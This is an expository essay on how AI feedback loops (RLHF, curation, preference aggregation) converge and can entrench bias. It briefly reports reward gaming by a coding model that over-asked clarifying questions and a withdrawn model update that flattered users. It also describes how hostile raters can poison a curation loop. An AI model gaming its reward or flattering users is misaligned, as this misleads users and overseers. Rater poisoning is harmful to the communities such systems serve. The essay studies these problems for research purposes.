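# Adapting AI to community feedback: convergence on community preferences and entrenchment of bias

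## The feedback loop and what it would mean for it to converge

Developers repeatedly adjust many AI systems to their users' judgments. Chatbot companies train their models on ratings of answers, social networks use votes to decide which fact-checking notes to display, and a few AI companies have asked members of the public to help write the principles their models follow. In each case, the judgments change the system and people then judge what the changed system produces, forming a feedback loop. Ideally, each round brings the system a little closer to what the community wants. But the people who give feedback may differ from the community or share a bias, and each round may further entrench that bias.

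A community is the group whose views the feedback is supposed to represent, such as the users of a product, the members of a platform or the adults of a country. The community preference is what its members would judge best if someone asked them all, and it may be a range of opinions rather than a single ranking. The feedback signal is the ratings, votes or choices that developers collect, and it can differ a good deal from the community preference.

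### Once round the loop

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a feedback loop in which each cycle takes about five hours. The company behind the code editor Cursor uses it to retrain Composer, its programming model. Composer answers programmers' requests, and the programmers react: they keep an edit or discard it, and they move on or write back to complain. The company's software converts these reactions into reward signals, which are numbers that represent good and bad results. Engineers then compute how to change the model's weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) and run the new version through test tasks. If it has not become noticeably worse, they release it, and programmers start reacting to the new version.

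Every feedback loop has these steps in some form: the system produces outputs, people judge them, someone combines the judgments, the system is updated, and it produces new outputs. Most loops run more slowly than Cursor's and collect judgments in other ways. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual methods, in which paid workers pick the better of two answers to the same question or ordinary users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Both methods record very little. A worker's choice shows only that the worker preferred one answer to the other, and both may have been wrong. A thumbs-down doesn't show whether the answer was false, rude or dangerous. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) stresses this limit for judgments about safety and fairness in particular.

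People can judge only the outputs they have seen. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, point out that a recommender system collects reactions only to the items it has recommended, and then retrains on those reactions. In a feedback loop, the current system therefore partly determines the evidence that shapes its next version, unlike a monthly opinion poll, whose questions do not depend on the previous month's answers.

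### Where the update can act

At Cursor, the update changes the model's weights. An update can also change the written rules a model follows or the filter that determines which outputs people see.

Written rules enter training through methods such as constitutional AI. As *Living constitutions* (2026) explains, developers write a document of principles, and the model uses them to criticise and revise its own outputs. The resulting AI-generated judgments replace or supplement human labels. A change to the document therefore changes the model's behaviour the next time it is trained. *Positive Alignment* (2026) traces how these documents have been changing from internal company policies into public, versioned specifications that outsiders can read and comment on. This makes a slower loop possible, in which people see how the model behaves and object to a principle, and the document's owner revises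 it.

A filter can leave the model itself unchanged. The system produces more than it shows, and people's votes select what appears. For example, Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, displays a note only when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Changing the rules or the filter is governance in the ordinary sense, because somebody with the power to do so sets terms for the whole community, including the people who never gave feedback and the people who voted the other way. New weights also affect everybody, but they have no readable content, whereas people can read a rule, dispute it and ask who had the authority to adopt it. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) examines the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and finds that the document plainly gives this authority to Anthropic. It argues that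 publishing the rules makes them transparent but not legitimate, because readers learn the rules but get no say in them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) extends the complaint to social platforms and search companies, and proposes moving the important rule-making into public forums.

Filters can act as governance even though they delete nothing, because deciding what people see differs little from deciding what exists. *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (2026), a review of twenty editions of a conference on social media research, counts warning labels as governance short of removal. It cites a study in which such labels covered a large share of election-related posts and were applied unevenly across accounts. By that standard, a filter that hides a note from almost everyone is also governance, since it limits the note at least as much as a label would.

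The difference also matters for convergence. Once engineers have built a loop like Cursor's, feedback changes the weights more or less automatically, whereas a rule book changes only if its owners choose to act on what they hear.

### How ratings become training

The best-known way to change a model's weights using feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a model that can already answer questions. People compare pairs of its answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, which scores answers so that people don't have to judge each one. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that score highly.

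The reward model usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into probabilities. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the difference matters, as Lambert notes, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

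The scores therefore do not distinguish a community that is nearly indifferent from one that is split. Suppose that people prefer A to B in 60% of comparisons. The formula gives A a lead of about 0.4 whether every person picks A six times in ten or 60% of people always pick A and 40% always pick B.

A reward model is only a stand-in for people's judgment, and a model that chases its scores without limit can end up with strange answers that score well and please nobody. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. In the standard form that Lambert gives, training maximises

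average score − β × distance from the reference model,

where the distance measures how differently the two models spread their probability over possible answers (its technical name is the Kullback-Leibler divergence). A large β keeps the model near its starting point, and a small β lets it chase the score.

In the best solution, the trained model's odds between answers A and B equal the reference model's odds multiplied by e^((a − b)/β). Suppose the reference model gives A and B equally often, and A scores one point higher than B, which means 73% of people's choices favour A. With β at 10, the trained model gives A 52% of the time. With β at 1, it gives A 73% of the time, matching the raters' choices. With β at 0.1, it gives A more than 99.99% of the time, even though more than a quarter of the choices favoured B. Engineers choose β for technical reasons, but it also determines how often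 the model gives the answers a minority prefers.

Lambert reports that leading models by 2026 go through many such rounds. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers refit the reward model, retrain the language model against it, and repeat. The result depends heavily on which model serves as the reference. If developers keep the original model as the reference and the scores stay fixed, the answer at β = 1 remains 73% for A after any number of rounds. If they instead use each round's result as the reference for the next, the odds of A multiply each time, and its probability rises from 73% after one round to 88% after two and above 99% after five. The penalty then slows the drift but doesn't limit how far it goes.

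### Three questions that people run together

A feedback loop converges when the system stops changing from round to round. Whether it converges, where it settles, and whether the community would prefer that result are separate questions. People discussing "alignment with users" often assume that if the system converges, it has settled on what the community would prefer.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the separation with a simulated recommender system. The system serves about a thousand users in two groups and predicts who will be interested in a certain item. In one run, users who do not get the recommendation leave, and each newcomer is more likely to come from whichever group is currently larger. The groups start at 496 and 504 members. The second group is on average less interested in the item, and after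 10,000 steps it has shrunk to 89 members and stays at that size. In another run, the two groups are equally interested, but the system begins by underestimating the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each recommendation yields new, accurate information about what users click on, and after 50,000 steps the error has disappeared.

Both runs converge. One ends with a group nearly gone from the platform, although neither group was short of members at the start. The other ends with a bias corrected. These are toy models with rules that the researchers chose, so they do not show which outcome is common. They do show that a stable system is not necessarily a good one and that a feedback loop does not necessarily make bias worse.

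Cursor's engineers met the same problem in a live product. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Training therefore began to favour clarifying questions over risky edits. Some such questions are welcome, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the rate of editing fell steeply until the engineers noticed and changed the reward. If they had not, the loop might well have converged on an assistant that asks questions and seldom edits. Jackson and colleagues are fairly optimistic about such episodes, because real users complain when a model games its score. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. That condition is hard to meet, because people can reward an answer in the moment and object to the pattern later, as happened in 2025 when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o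 update that flattered users.

The third question also assumes that the community has a preference to compare the system with, but a divided community may not have a single one. Suppose three equal groups rank three possible answers. The first group ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the community then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each member's ranking is consistent. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, calls this a Condorcet cycle.

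No set of scores can express such a pattern, since A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent a community's majority preferences if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle. A loop that kept replacing its current answer with one that a majority liked better would move from A to C to B and back to A, and never settle. A loop built on scores would settle, but on a ranking that contradicts the majority on at least one pair of answers.

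If a community is less sharply divided, say with 60% wanting A and 40% wanting B, a system might always give A, give each answer in proportion to its support, or look for an answer C that both groups can accept. All three respond to the community's views. Which one counts as following the community preference is a question about fairness, and collecting more ratings can't settle it.

### Why more feedback does not cure bias

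Suppose the community does have a clear preference and the only problem is measuring it. If we ask 10,000 randomly chosen people whether they approve of an answer, and the true share who approve is near 50%, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000, or half a percentage point. With a million people, it falls to a twentieth of a point. This kind of noise shrinks as data accumulate, and in a loop the errors from different rounds tend to offset each other.

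A systematic bias is an error in the same direction each time. If the true approval rate is 50% but all the raters lean 3 points toward approval, perhaps because the answer sounds confident, then 10,000 raters will report about 53%, and so will a million. The larger sample makes the estimate look more precise, which gives more confidence in the wrong number.

Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size. *Missing data as data* defines this as the size of the simple random sample that would be just as accurate, counting both chance error and bias. With a 3-point tilt, the 10,000 raters give an estimate about as accurate as a simple random sample of 270 people would. The million raters only raise that to about 278.

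Real surveys have done worse. In the spring of 2021, a survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week on COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. Harvard (2021) reported that by the end of May the survey's estimate of uptake was 70%, while the official figure was 53%. One would expect an error of 17 points from a random sample of about nine people.

Feedback to an AI system can become biased at several points. The people who rate its outputs may differ from the community. They can compare only the outputs the system shows them. They may be unable to tell a correct answer from a persuasive one, or safe code from code that merely runs. The rule for combining votes may also favour some raters, for instance those who rate most often, if it counts ratings when it should count people.

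Participation bias, the difference between those who give feedback and the community they are taken to represent, is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose a community is split evenly over a chatbot's style, and the half that likes it rates 4% of the answers it sees, while the half that dislikes it rates 1%. If each half sees a thousand answers, the chatbot gets 40 favourable ratings and 10 unfavourable ones. Measured support is 40 out of 50, or 80%, while true support is 50%. This happens even though every rating is honest, and another year of ratings would give the same figure.

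If the developers know which half each rater belongs to, they can correct for this by counting each rating from the quieter half four times. Stanford's *Whose?*, a textbook chapter on whose preferences AI systems learn, recommends corrections of this kind but notes that they make the estimate noisier, since a few people now carry more weight. The larger obstacle is that a thumbs-up button does not record which half its user belongs to, and the developers may not know that the raters are divided.

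Equal participation would not fully solve the problem either. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) kept the number of items each person judged and the number of judgments each item received fixed, and varied only who judged what, based on people's past judgments. Everyone judged truthfully. In experiments on the safety of conversational AI and on hazards in videos, the assignment could still change the scores a model learned and the decisions based on them.

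So far the error in the 80% figure is fixed. It becomes entrenchment, a bias that later rounds strengthen or make harder to undo, if the system's response leads the quieter half to rate even less often. Suppose the developers treat the 80% as accurate and push the style further, and the people who dislike it now rate half as often. Measured support rises to 89% even though nobody has changed their mind.

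How far this can go depends on how strongly people react. Stanford offers a small model in which a group that the system serves well supplies more data, and more data improve the service to that group. One group starts with a 10% advantage in quality. If next round's quality grows as the 1.2th power of this round's, the advantage reaches 80% after ten rounds, and after fifteen the favoured group's service is more than four times as good. With a power of 0.8 instead, the advantage shrinks to 1% after ten rounds. Whether the advantage grows or shrinks depends on whether the exponent is above or below one, and the chapter's exponent is illustrative, not measured in any system.

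## Proofs for a community with one fixed set of preferences

Researchers can prove where a feedback loop ends up if training is idealised and the community is the easiest kind to serve, one whose members all want the same thing and never change their minds. The proofs are encouraging about convergence but much less so about bias, because the same equations that show a loop converging on the community's favourite answer also show it converging just as reliably on whatever scores highest because of errors in the feedback signal.

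### Training on the outputs people pick

The image generator Midjourney answers each request with four pictures, and the user can pick one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, and developers can train new image models on it. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) call the picking curation. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, they work out what happens when curation and training repeat for many rounds.

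In their model, each round starts with K outputs from the current model. A user picks one of them, and developers train the next model on the picks. Every output x has a reward r(x), a number for how much users like it, and

P(the user picks x) = e^(r(x)) / (the sum of e^r over the K outputs on show).

When users choose between two outputs, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Training is perfect, meaning the next model produces each output exactly as often as users picked it.

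The effect of one round is easy to derive when K is large. If the current model produces x with probability p(x), then about K × p(x) of the outputs on show are copies of x. The sum in the formula is about K times the average of e^r, so each copy wins with probability e^(r(x)) / (K × the average of e^r). The two Ks cancel, which leaves

new p(x) = p(x) × e^(r(x)) / (the average of e^r).

Each round therefore multiplies the probability of an output x by e^(r(x)), where r(x) is its reward, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. After t rounds the factor is e^(t × r(x)).

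RLHF with penalty β multiplies the reference model's probabilities by e^(r(x)/β), so t rounds of picking give the same result as RLHF with β = 1/t. Ten rounds correspond to a penalty of 0.1 and fifty rounds to 0.02. A developer who keeps training on images that people liked is in effect running RLHF with an ever weaker penalty, perhaps without knowing it. Each round moves the model a little further from the original, although nobody has fitted a reward model or recorded which outputs the users rejected.

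The update also shows why the average reward rises. The new average of e^r equals the old average plus the variance of e^r divided by the old average. A variance is never negative, so the average never falls. It also can't exceed the value for the best output, so the gains must shrink to zero, and the variance with them. In the limit, all the model's outputs have the same reward, and Ferbach and colleagues prove that this is the highest reward the starting model could reach. For smaller K, they prove a similar inequality in which the guaranteed gain is multiplied by (K − 1)/K, so showing fewer outputs slows convergence but doesn't change the limit.

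The loop converges to a model with very little variety. Outputs that tie exactly for first place keep their original proportions, and all others disappear, including those that users liked almost as much. "Best" also means only the best of what the first model could already produce. The loop just reweights those outputs, so an excellent answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero.

### When the raters share an error

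So far the picks have reflected what users want. Now suppose answer B is truly better than answer A by 0.05, but all the raters share an error that adds 0.15 to A, perhaps because A sounds more confident. A then leads by 0.10 in the picks, and each round multiplies its odds by e^0.1, or about 1.105. Starting from even odds, the probability of A rises to 73% after 10 rounds and 99.3% after 50, so the loop converges on the wrong answer. Without the error, the probability of B would have been 62% after 10 rounds and 92% after 50.

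These figures assume that many outputs are shown. With four, as on Midjourney, A takes about 13 rounds to reach 73% and about 67 rounds to reach 99.3%.

The community loses little true reward, since it ends up with an answer only 0.05 worse than the best one. The loss can never exceed the difference between the largest and smallest errors, which is 0.15 here. But the better answer has almost vanished and takes a long time to bring back, so the bias is entrenched even though the error itself never grew. If the raters lost their error after round 50 and began to pick B by its true margin of 0.05, the odds would move back half as fast as they moved away, and the model would need another 100 rounds to return to even odds.

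Ferbach and colleagues name a plausible source of shared error. Developers selected images for LAION-Aesthetics, a large training collection, with a reward model trained on ratings from the Simulacra Aesthetic Captions dataset. According to that dataset's documentation, the raters were mostly from Western, educated and rich societies. Any taste those raters shared would enter the loop as if everyone had it.

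An experiment tested whether a loop amplifies a bias in this way, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. An image classifier, a network that recognises a picture's class, was used to simulate the users' choices. In each of ten rounds, the generator produced 50,000 images and then trained on the 2,500 that the simulated users chose. When the reward was the classifier's probability that a picture showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes, as the proof predicts.

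A second run is more relevant to bias. Its reward was the classifier's confidence in its best guess, whatever the class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the proportions of the ten classes drifted further apart over the rounds. Three repeat runs gave similar curves. This reward looks neutral, and a developer might well choose it as a rough measure of picture quality. No human took part, so the experiment doesn't show which biases people have, but it confirms that a loop can amplify a preference that nobody intended to express.

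Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method. Their model estimates the coefficients of a linear equation, generates new data from that estimate, and retrains on whatever a verifier accepts. The verifier accepts a data point if it is close enough to what the verifier believes, which may be wrong. They prove that if the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the estimate converges on the verifier's belief, whatever the true coefficients are. In their simulations, a stricter verifier made the estimate converge faster, but to the same value.

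Their result also explains why such a loop can seem to work at first. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's value is 11, the first estimate is 7, and each round closes half the remaining distance to 11. The estimates run 7, 9, 10, 10.5, 10.75. The error falls from 3 to zero in two rounds and then climbs back towards 1, so a developer who checked only those two rounds would conclude that the method worked.

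Yi and colleagues saw some of this outside linear equations. They trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds, each time on the 10% of its outputs that a second network rated most realistic. When the second network had been trained on 60,000 real images, the generator became almost as good as one trained directly on all of them. With weaker second networks, the generator stopped improving early or began to get worse. A small language model that wrote news summaries also improved over several rounds and then levelled off. Filtering can therefore help a lot, but its long-run benefit depends on the filter.

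### What reference data change

Developers can restrain a loop by mixing in reference data, which come from outside it. These may be real photographs, or outputs saved from the original model. If a share α of each round's training data is reference data, the update becomes

new p(x) = α × (x's share of the reference data) + (1 − α) × (x's share of the picks).

Ferbach and colleagues prove that a loop that starts from the reference model still improves on that model's average reward, and that it stays within a fixed distance of the reference if α is greater than (K − 1)/K. They do not prove that the loop converges. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, prove that under the same condition it converges to the same end point from any starting model.

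With two outputs shown, the condition requires more than half of the training data to come from outside the loop, and with four, more than three quarters. The condition is sufficient, but Zhao and colleagues leave open whether loops with less reference data also settle. They show that in the limit of very many outputs, any positive share of reference data is enough, provided that the data include the best answer.

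They also show that a loop without reference data is fragile. If the model can produce outputs nearly as good as the best one, an arbitrarily small error in the reward can lead to an end state that has nothing in common with the original one. In the example of A and B, an error of 0.04 in A's favour would not change the end state, while an error of 0.06 would change it from 100% B to 100% A. With enough reference data, a small error changes the end state only slightly.

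Zhao and colleagues give a formula for the end point when many outputs are on show. Applied to A and B, with reference data split evenly between the two, it gives these results:

| Share of reference data | Final share of A, with the rater error | Final share of B, without the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 95% | 91% |
| 10% | 69% | 61% |
| 50% | 52% | 51% |

Reference data reduce the harm from the error, but they reduce the benefit of honest feedback about as much. This is unavoidable, because nothing in the mixture distinguishes an error from a preference. With 10% reference data, A still wins. The reference data do make the error easier to correct later, because they keep B's share at 5% or more and a correction can build on that share. The loop also inherits any bias in the reference data.

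The CIFAR-10 experiment is consistent with this. When Ferbach and colleagues used two thirds real photographs and one third picks, the ten classes stayed roughly equal. The average reward still rose for a while, then levelled off.

### When some of the raters are hostile

Besides errors that all raters share, a feedback loop may have a minority of raters who want to sabotage it. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, give the example of a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a competitor's platform. They use Ferbach and colleagues' model but let a share φ of the picks come from hostile users with their own reward q.

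With many outputs on show, the average of e^r, which measures how well the model serves its ordinary users, changes in each round by

(1 − φ) × variance of e^r / average of e^r + φ × covariance of e^r and e^q / average of e^q.

The covariance is positive if the hostile users tend to favour the same outputs as everyone else, and negative if they tend to favour the opposite ones. When it is positive or zero, which is Wei and Zhang's correlation condition, neither term can be negative and the loop keeps improving. Many careless or eccentric raters satisfy this condition, since they may have odd tastes but still avoid a blurred picture. When the covariance is negative, improvement is no longer guaranteed. The loop may still improve if the hostile share is small, or it may oscillate or get worse.

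How small the share of hostile users must be depends on how consistently each group picks. Suppose A and B are at even odds, and ordinary users prefer B by 0.05, so they choose it in 51% of head-to-head comparisons. Hostile users prefer A by 1, so they choose it in 73%. By the formula, A gains ground once hostile users make up slightly more than 5% of the total. Such a small share is enough because ordinary users have only a mild preference, so their picks mostly cancel out.

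The shared rater error is the case φ = 1, in which everyone chooses using the wrong reward. With only A and B available, the covariance is negative and quality falls from the first round. If there is also a terrible third answer that raters correctly avoid, the covariance is positive at first, so quality rises until that answer has nearly disappeared. The drift from B to A then lowers quality again. Yi and colleagues found the same pattern of early gains followed by a partial reversal.

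Wei and Zhang tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with simulated users who preferred the ten classes in a fixed order, with airplanes first. The attackers could reverse 20% of the recorded comparisons. When they chose the reversals that made the covariance as negative as possible, the generator ended up producing mostly the classes that users liked least. When they reversed 20% at random, the generator still produced a fair number of airplanes and cars, though results varied a good deal between runs. Random reversals weaken the signal but do not change its direction on average. The images stayed about as sharp under attack, so checking picture quality would not have revealed the problem.

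Adding real photographs did not restore the users' preferences either. It pulled the class proportions towards those of the real photographs, as expected from the A and B table. Wei and Zhang conclude that reference data alone are not a defence. Removing unusual ratings risks removing those of honest minority members, who can look like attackers. The experiment did give the attackers one advantage, because they knew how many of their reversals would reach the training data.

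### Comparisons drawn from the current model

The proofs so far give every output a single reward, which rules out cyclic preferences. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, drop that restriction. They study Identity Preference Optimization, a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons between pairs of answers, with no reward model in between. It has an exact solution:

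new p(x) is proportional to (reference p(x)) × e^(s × w(x)).

Here w(x) is the share of its comparisons that x wins, and s is the strength of the update, the inverse of the penalty β. An answer's win rate depends on its opponents, so the result depends on which answers the developers put into the comparisons. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed way of choosing opponents guarantees that an answer that beats every other answer gets the highest probability.

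Developers often draw the opposing answers from the current model, which widens the gap between the answers it gives most often. For example, a question might have two good answers and eight poor ones. People prefer the best answer to the second best 73% of the time, and both good answers beat the poor ones 98% or 99% of the time. If all ten appear equally often, the best answer wins 92% of its comparisons and the second best wins 86%, because both are mostly compared with poor answers. If the current model already gives each good answer 45% of the time, the two are mostly compared with each other, and their win rates are 65% and 44%. The gap grows from 6 points to 21, although people's preferences haven't changed. With s at 10, the best answer's odds over the second best, relative to the reference model, rise from 1.7 to about 8.

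Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this for preferences that they call strongly transitive. This means that the answers can be ranked, and that the preference between any two answers is at least as strong as the preference between either of them and an answer ranked between them. If the win rates also meet a further condition, shifting the comparisons towards higher-ranked answers always widens the gap.

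They then let the loop run. One setting, *m*, is the share of compared answers that come from the current model. Another, *f*, sets how closely the reference model follows the current one, from 0 if the reference never changes to 1 if developers replace it after every round. Suppose there are only two answers, and people prefer A to B 60% of the time. A's win rate is then always 10 points higher than B's. If the original reference gives both answers equally often, the log of A's odds settles at 0.1 × s / (1 − f). With s at 4, a fixed reference leaves A at 60%, matching the community, while an *f* of 0.9 brings A to 98%. With *f* at 1, A's odds grow without limit and B disappears.

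This also holds for more than two answers. Chen and colleagues prove that when preferences are strongly transitive with a strict ranking, a fully refreshed reference always leads to collapse onto the top answer. With a partly refreshed reference, the model gets arbitrarily close to collapse when s × m / (1 − f) is large enough. Choosing a more varied original model does not fundamentally prevent collapse, because later rounds dilute its influence.

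Cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) can keep the model from settling. If it produces slightly too much A, then C wins more comparisons and becomes more common, followed by B and then A again. These swings die out if the updates are weak, until the model gives each answer a third of the time, but strong updates overshoot every time and keep the swings going.

For a symmetrical cycle in which each answer beats the next with probability 1/2 + c, Chen and colleagues prove that the loop oscillates around the even split if

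f² + (c × s × m)² / 3 > 1.

They also give a condition that guarantees stability for any preferences. In the symmetrical cycle it works out as

f + 0.87 × c × s × m < 1.

When each answer beats the next 70% of the time and the current model writes all the compared answers, a loop with a fixed reference is sure to settle if *s* is below about 5.8 and oscillates if *s* is above about 8.7. With *f* at 0.9, these limits drop to about 0.6 and 3.8. With *f* at 1, the loop oscillates however small the update. Taking half of the compared answers from a fixed outside source doubles all four limits. It therefore helps to keep the reference model mostly fixed, use smaller updates, and compare some answers that the current model did not write.

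To check this on real data, Chen and colleagues built small sets of preferences from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers on several qualities. They obtained 118 cyclic sets and 4,924 strongly transitive ones, each with four answers, and ran their equations for 3,000 rounds without using a language model. Stronger updates and a reference that followed more closely produced larger swings in the cyclic sets and less variety in the others. For each pair of answers, the researchers randomly chose which quality to compare, which can create a cycle that no single person holds. The 118 cases therefore show that the mechanism works on realistic numbers, but they are a poor guide to how common cycles are.

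### How much data would reveal a biased signal

Gaikwad (2025) argues in *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* that it can be extremely hard for developers to detect a bias before a loop entrenches it. According to the paper, if feedback is biased on only a small share of cases, any learning method needs exponentially many samples to tell apart two possible versions of what people want. Gaikwad claims the problem becomes manageable once developers know which cases are affected.

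The proof does not support the word "exponentially". It assumes that cases arrive independently at random and that a fixed share h of them are problem cases. The two versions of what people want differ only on those. On a problem case, a comparison favours one answer with probability 1/2 + ε if the first version is true and 1/2 − ε if the second is. Let γ be the loss from acting on the wrong version. Gaikwad proves that after n comparisons the expected loss is at least

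(γ / 4) × e^(−n × h × κ), where κ is about 8ε² for small ε.

This minimum loss shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons. The number of comparisons needed to reduce it to a given fraction of γ is proportional to 1/(h × ε²), which is the usual rate for detecting a weak signal in a small part of the data. If 1% of cases are problem cases and comparisons on those cases split 60 to 40, the minimum loss falls to a hundredth of γ after about 4,000 comparisons. Halving the share of problem cases doubles the number of comparisons needed.

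Knowing where the problem cases are does not change the rate. In the same example, Gaikwad's method for that situation has to go through about 23,000 cases to guarantee the same loss, but people need to judge only the 230 or so problem cases among them. Finding out where feedback is unreliable is thus good advice because it saves labels, not because of an exponential barrier.

A more serious difficulty is that the theorem assumes the two versions produce different votes. When raters share an error, they produce the same votes. For example, the votes favour A by 0.10 both when A is better by 0.10 and when B is better by 0.05 but a shared error adds 0.15 to A. Developers then need other evidence, such as a check of the answers against the facts.

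### What the proofs take for granted

All of these results assume that the community's preferences stay fixed. In Ferbach and colleagues' model, users judge an answer in round 50 exactly as they did in round 1, even if they have seen little else in between. If exposure makes people like an answer more, the loop itself can change which answer has the highest reward. The models also reduce the community to one set of scores or win rates. Zhao and colleagues allow raters to differ but average them into a single score for each output, which hides any disagreement between groups. Finally, the feedback signal follows the same rule in every round, whereas in practice developers may retrain the reward model as they go.

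The training is just as idealised. In most of the proofs, each round produces the best possible model for its data, and Wei and Zhang acknowledge that real training may stop short of this. Several of the exact formulas also hold only with unlimited data. Under these conditions, a rare answer becomes rarer but never disappears in a finite number of rounds. With 2,500 picks per round, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, an answer that makes up one pick in 10,000 would be missing from about 78% of the training sets. A model that stops producing that answer may never produce it again without reference data, so real loops could lose variety sooner than the equations suggest.

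Most of the proofs also consider only one model in isolation. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that train partly on each other's outputs, as happens when generated text and images circulate on the web. Both models still stabilize if each one's training data include enough real data. But more curation no longer always brings a model closer to its users' preferences, as it does in the single-model case. Curating one model changes what the other learns, which in turn affects the first through the data they share. Zhang and colleagues identify conditions under which extra curation makes a model serve its own users worse, and in their experiments more curation did not always help.

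## Proofs for a divided community

Members of a community usually disagree, so a feedback loop that converges reaches some balance between their views. That balance depends on how developers combine the votes. Developers can set it without noticing, for example when they choose which answers raters compare.

### One set of votes, two winners

Suppose a chatbot can answer a question in three ways, A, B and C. In a community of 100 people, 55 rank the answers A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 55 to 45. Everybody prefers B to C, so B wins 100% of its comparisons with C and 45% of those with A, an average of 72.5%. A's average is 55% and C's is 22.5%.

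Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that ordinary reward-model training ranks answers by their average win rate, if raters compare all pairs equally often. Voting theorists call this average the Borda count. Training adjusts each answer's score until the Bradley-Terry formula predicts as many wins for it as the raters recorded, so an answer's rank depends on its total wins, regardless of which answers it beat. In the example, the best-fitting scores put B about 0.53 ahead of A. The formula then predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, but only 45% do.

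The case for A is that a majority prefers it to each alternative, so if the developers released B, most of the community would vote to replace it with A. The case for B is that everybody ranks it first or second, while 45% rank A last. If a second choice is worth half as much as a first choice and a last choice is worth nothing, B gives an average satisfaction of 0.725 and A gives 0.55.

That calculation depends on how much the 55 people like their second choice. If B is worth less than about 18% of A to them, A gives more satisfaction on average. Each comparison records which answer a person prefers but not how strongly, so the votes can't show which answer gives more satisfaction on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only such comparisons can always rank answers by average satisfaction. The Borda count produces the right ranking if opinions vary independently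 and in the same way around every answer's average, but it can fail badly when an answer matters a great deal to a few people.

Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on everyone's choices teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, which helps most users slightly and seriously harms the few who need the money. Users' incomes are "hidden context", the authors' term for anything that affects people's choices but does not reach the reward model.

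The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If the 55 people who want A pretended to rank C above B, B's average would fall to 45% and C's would rise to 50%, and A would win.

Developers can look for signs of unknown divisions among their raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of a single number. They used a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, but left out which instruction each rater had followed. On the helpfulness data alone, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores, and on the harmlessness data alone, 77%. On the combined data, the figure fell to 53%, which suggested that an unrecorded factor was affecting the raters' choices.

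The ranges also helped in scoring safe answers above harmful ones. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. When the researchers instead judged each answer by the bottom of its range, the best version made this mistake for 13% of the prompts and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers.

### The winner can change between rounds

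In the example, B leads only because raters also see C. If they see only A and B, A wins 55 to 45. If a share c of the answers that raters compare are copies of C, B's average win rate exceeds A's by 0.5 × c − 0.05, so B is ahead only when C makes up more than 10% of the compared answers.

Suppose developers repeatedly apply the update that Chen and colleagues studied, drawing all the compared answers from the current model and replacing the reference model after every round. C's share shrinks relative to A's and B's throughout. Starting from equal shares, with an update strength of 1, B rises to about 55% of the model's answers by round 8. By then C has fallen below 10%, and A has begun to catch up with B. A overtakes B in round 16 and makes up 99% of the answers after about 110 rounds.

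If the developers had kept using the original comparisons, in which C appeared a third of the time, B would have won permanently. The same opinions can therefore lead to either answer, depending on whether developers refresh the comparisons. In this case, refreshing them eventually leads to the majority's favourite, but only after a long period in which the minority's favourite is ahead.

### Preference collapse and matching the spread of opinion

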